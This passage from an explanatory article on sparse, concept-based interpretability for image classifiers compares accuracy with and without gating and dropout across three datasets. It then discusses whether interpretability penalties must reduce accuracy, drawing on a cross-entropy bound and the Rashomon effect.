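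Schrodi and colleagues also added a gate that subtracts a learned threshold from each concept's activation and sets negative results to zero. A penalty that is almost entirely l1 keeps the gate's outputs sparse. They compared the full method with a version that had neither the gate nor dropout:

| Photographs | Original network | Neither gate nor dropout | Both | Concepts used per picture, with both |
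|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.9% | 79.6% | 79.0% | 21 of 3,000 |
| Birds | 76.7% | 74.6% | 74.6% | 81 of 200 |
| Scenes | 53.7% | 51.9% | 50.9% | 51 of 1,825 |

On all three datasets, most of the lost accuracy came from replacing the original readout with one based on concepts. Making the concepts sparse lowered accuracy by another 0.6 points on ImageNet, one point on scenes and almost nothing on birds. Accuracy may fall more on scenes because recognising a kitchen or a street depends on many objects. However, the bird classifier still used 40% of its concepts, so its sparsity was also much milder.

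Weakening the gate's penalty and the dropout closed the accuracy gap with the version that had neither. Accuracy also rose with the number of available concepts, and the method beat two earlier ones across the range the researchers tested. These curves are better evidence than the table's single settings, because the earlier methods used different numbers of concepts.

### Whether interpretability must cost accuracy

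Many researchers expect a trade-off because a penalty gives training a second goal. If training finds the best possible network, adding a penalty can't lower the training cross-entropy. It can't raise it without limit either. If a known network has cross-entropy $C_0$ and penalty $P_0$, the best penalised network has a cross-entropy $C$ of at most

$$C\le C_0+\lambda P_0 ,$$

because otherwise the known network would have a lower total loss. In the bird example with λ = 0.01, the limit is 0.053 + 0.0175, or about 0.07.

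This limit applies to the average over all pictures, so the increase can be much larger for a small group. If an average increase of 0.0175 came entirely from 1% of the pictures, their average cross-entropy would rise by 1.75, enough to reduce a probability of 0.9 for the correct class to 0.16. The limit also assumes that training finds the best network, which it may not do in practice.

The opposing view is that many networks are about equally accurate (the Rashomon effect), so a penalty can select an interpretable one with little loss of accuracy. Cybiński and colleagues use this effect to explain their flat accuracy curve. They note that noisier data tend to allow more equally good models, and that when there are many such models, a simple and accurate one often exists. On this view, the penalties should reduce accuracy least where noise already limits it, and more where the classes differ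 in fine but reliable details.

Qin and colleagues cite some studies in which sparsity hurt accuracy or destabilised training, and others, including 2019 work by Cynthia Rudin, in which interpretable models rivalled opaque ones. Their own classification results show that a trade-off isn't inevitable, but one appeared when they used the same model for retrieval.

An l1 penalty may not find a sparse and accurate network even if one exists. In the digit task of Gupta and colleagues, strong l1 penalties failed, but an adaptive threshold succeeded with even sparser activations.
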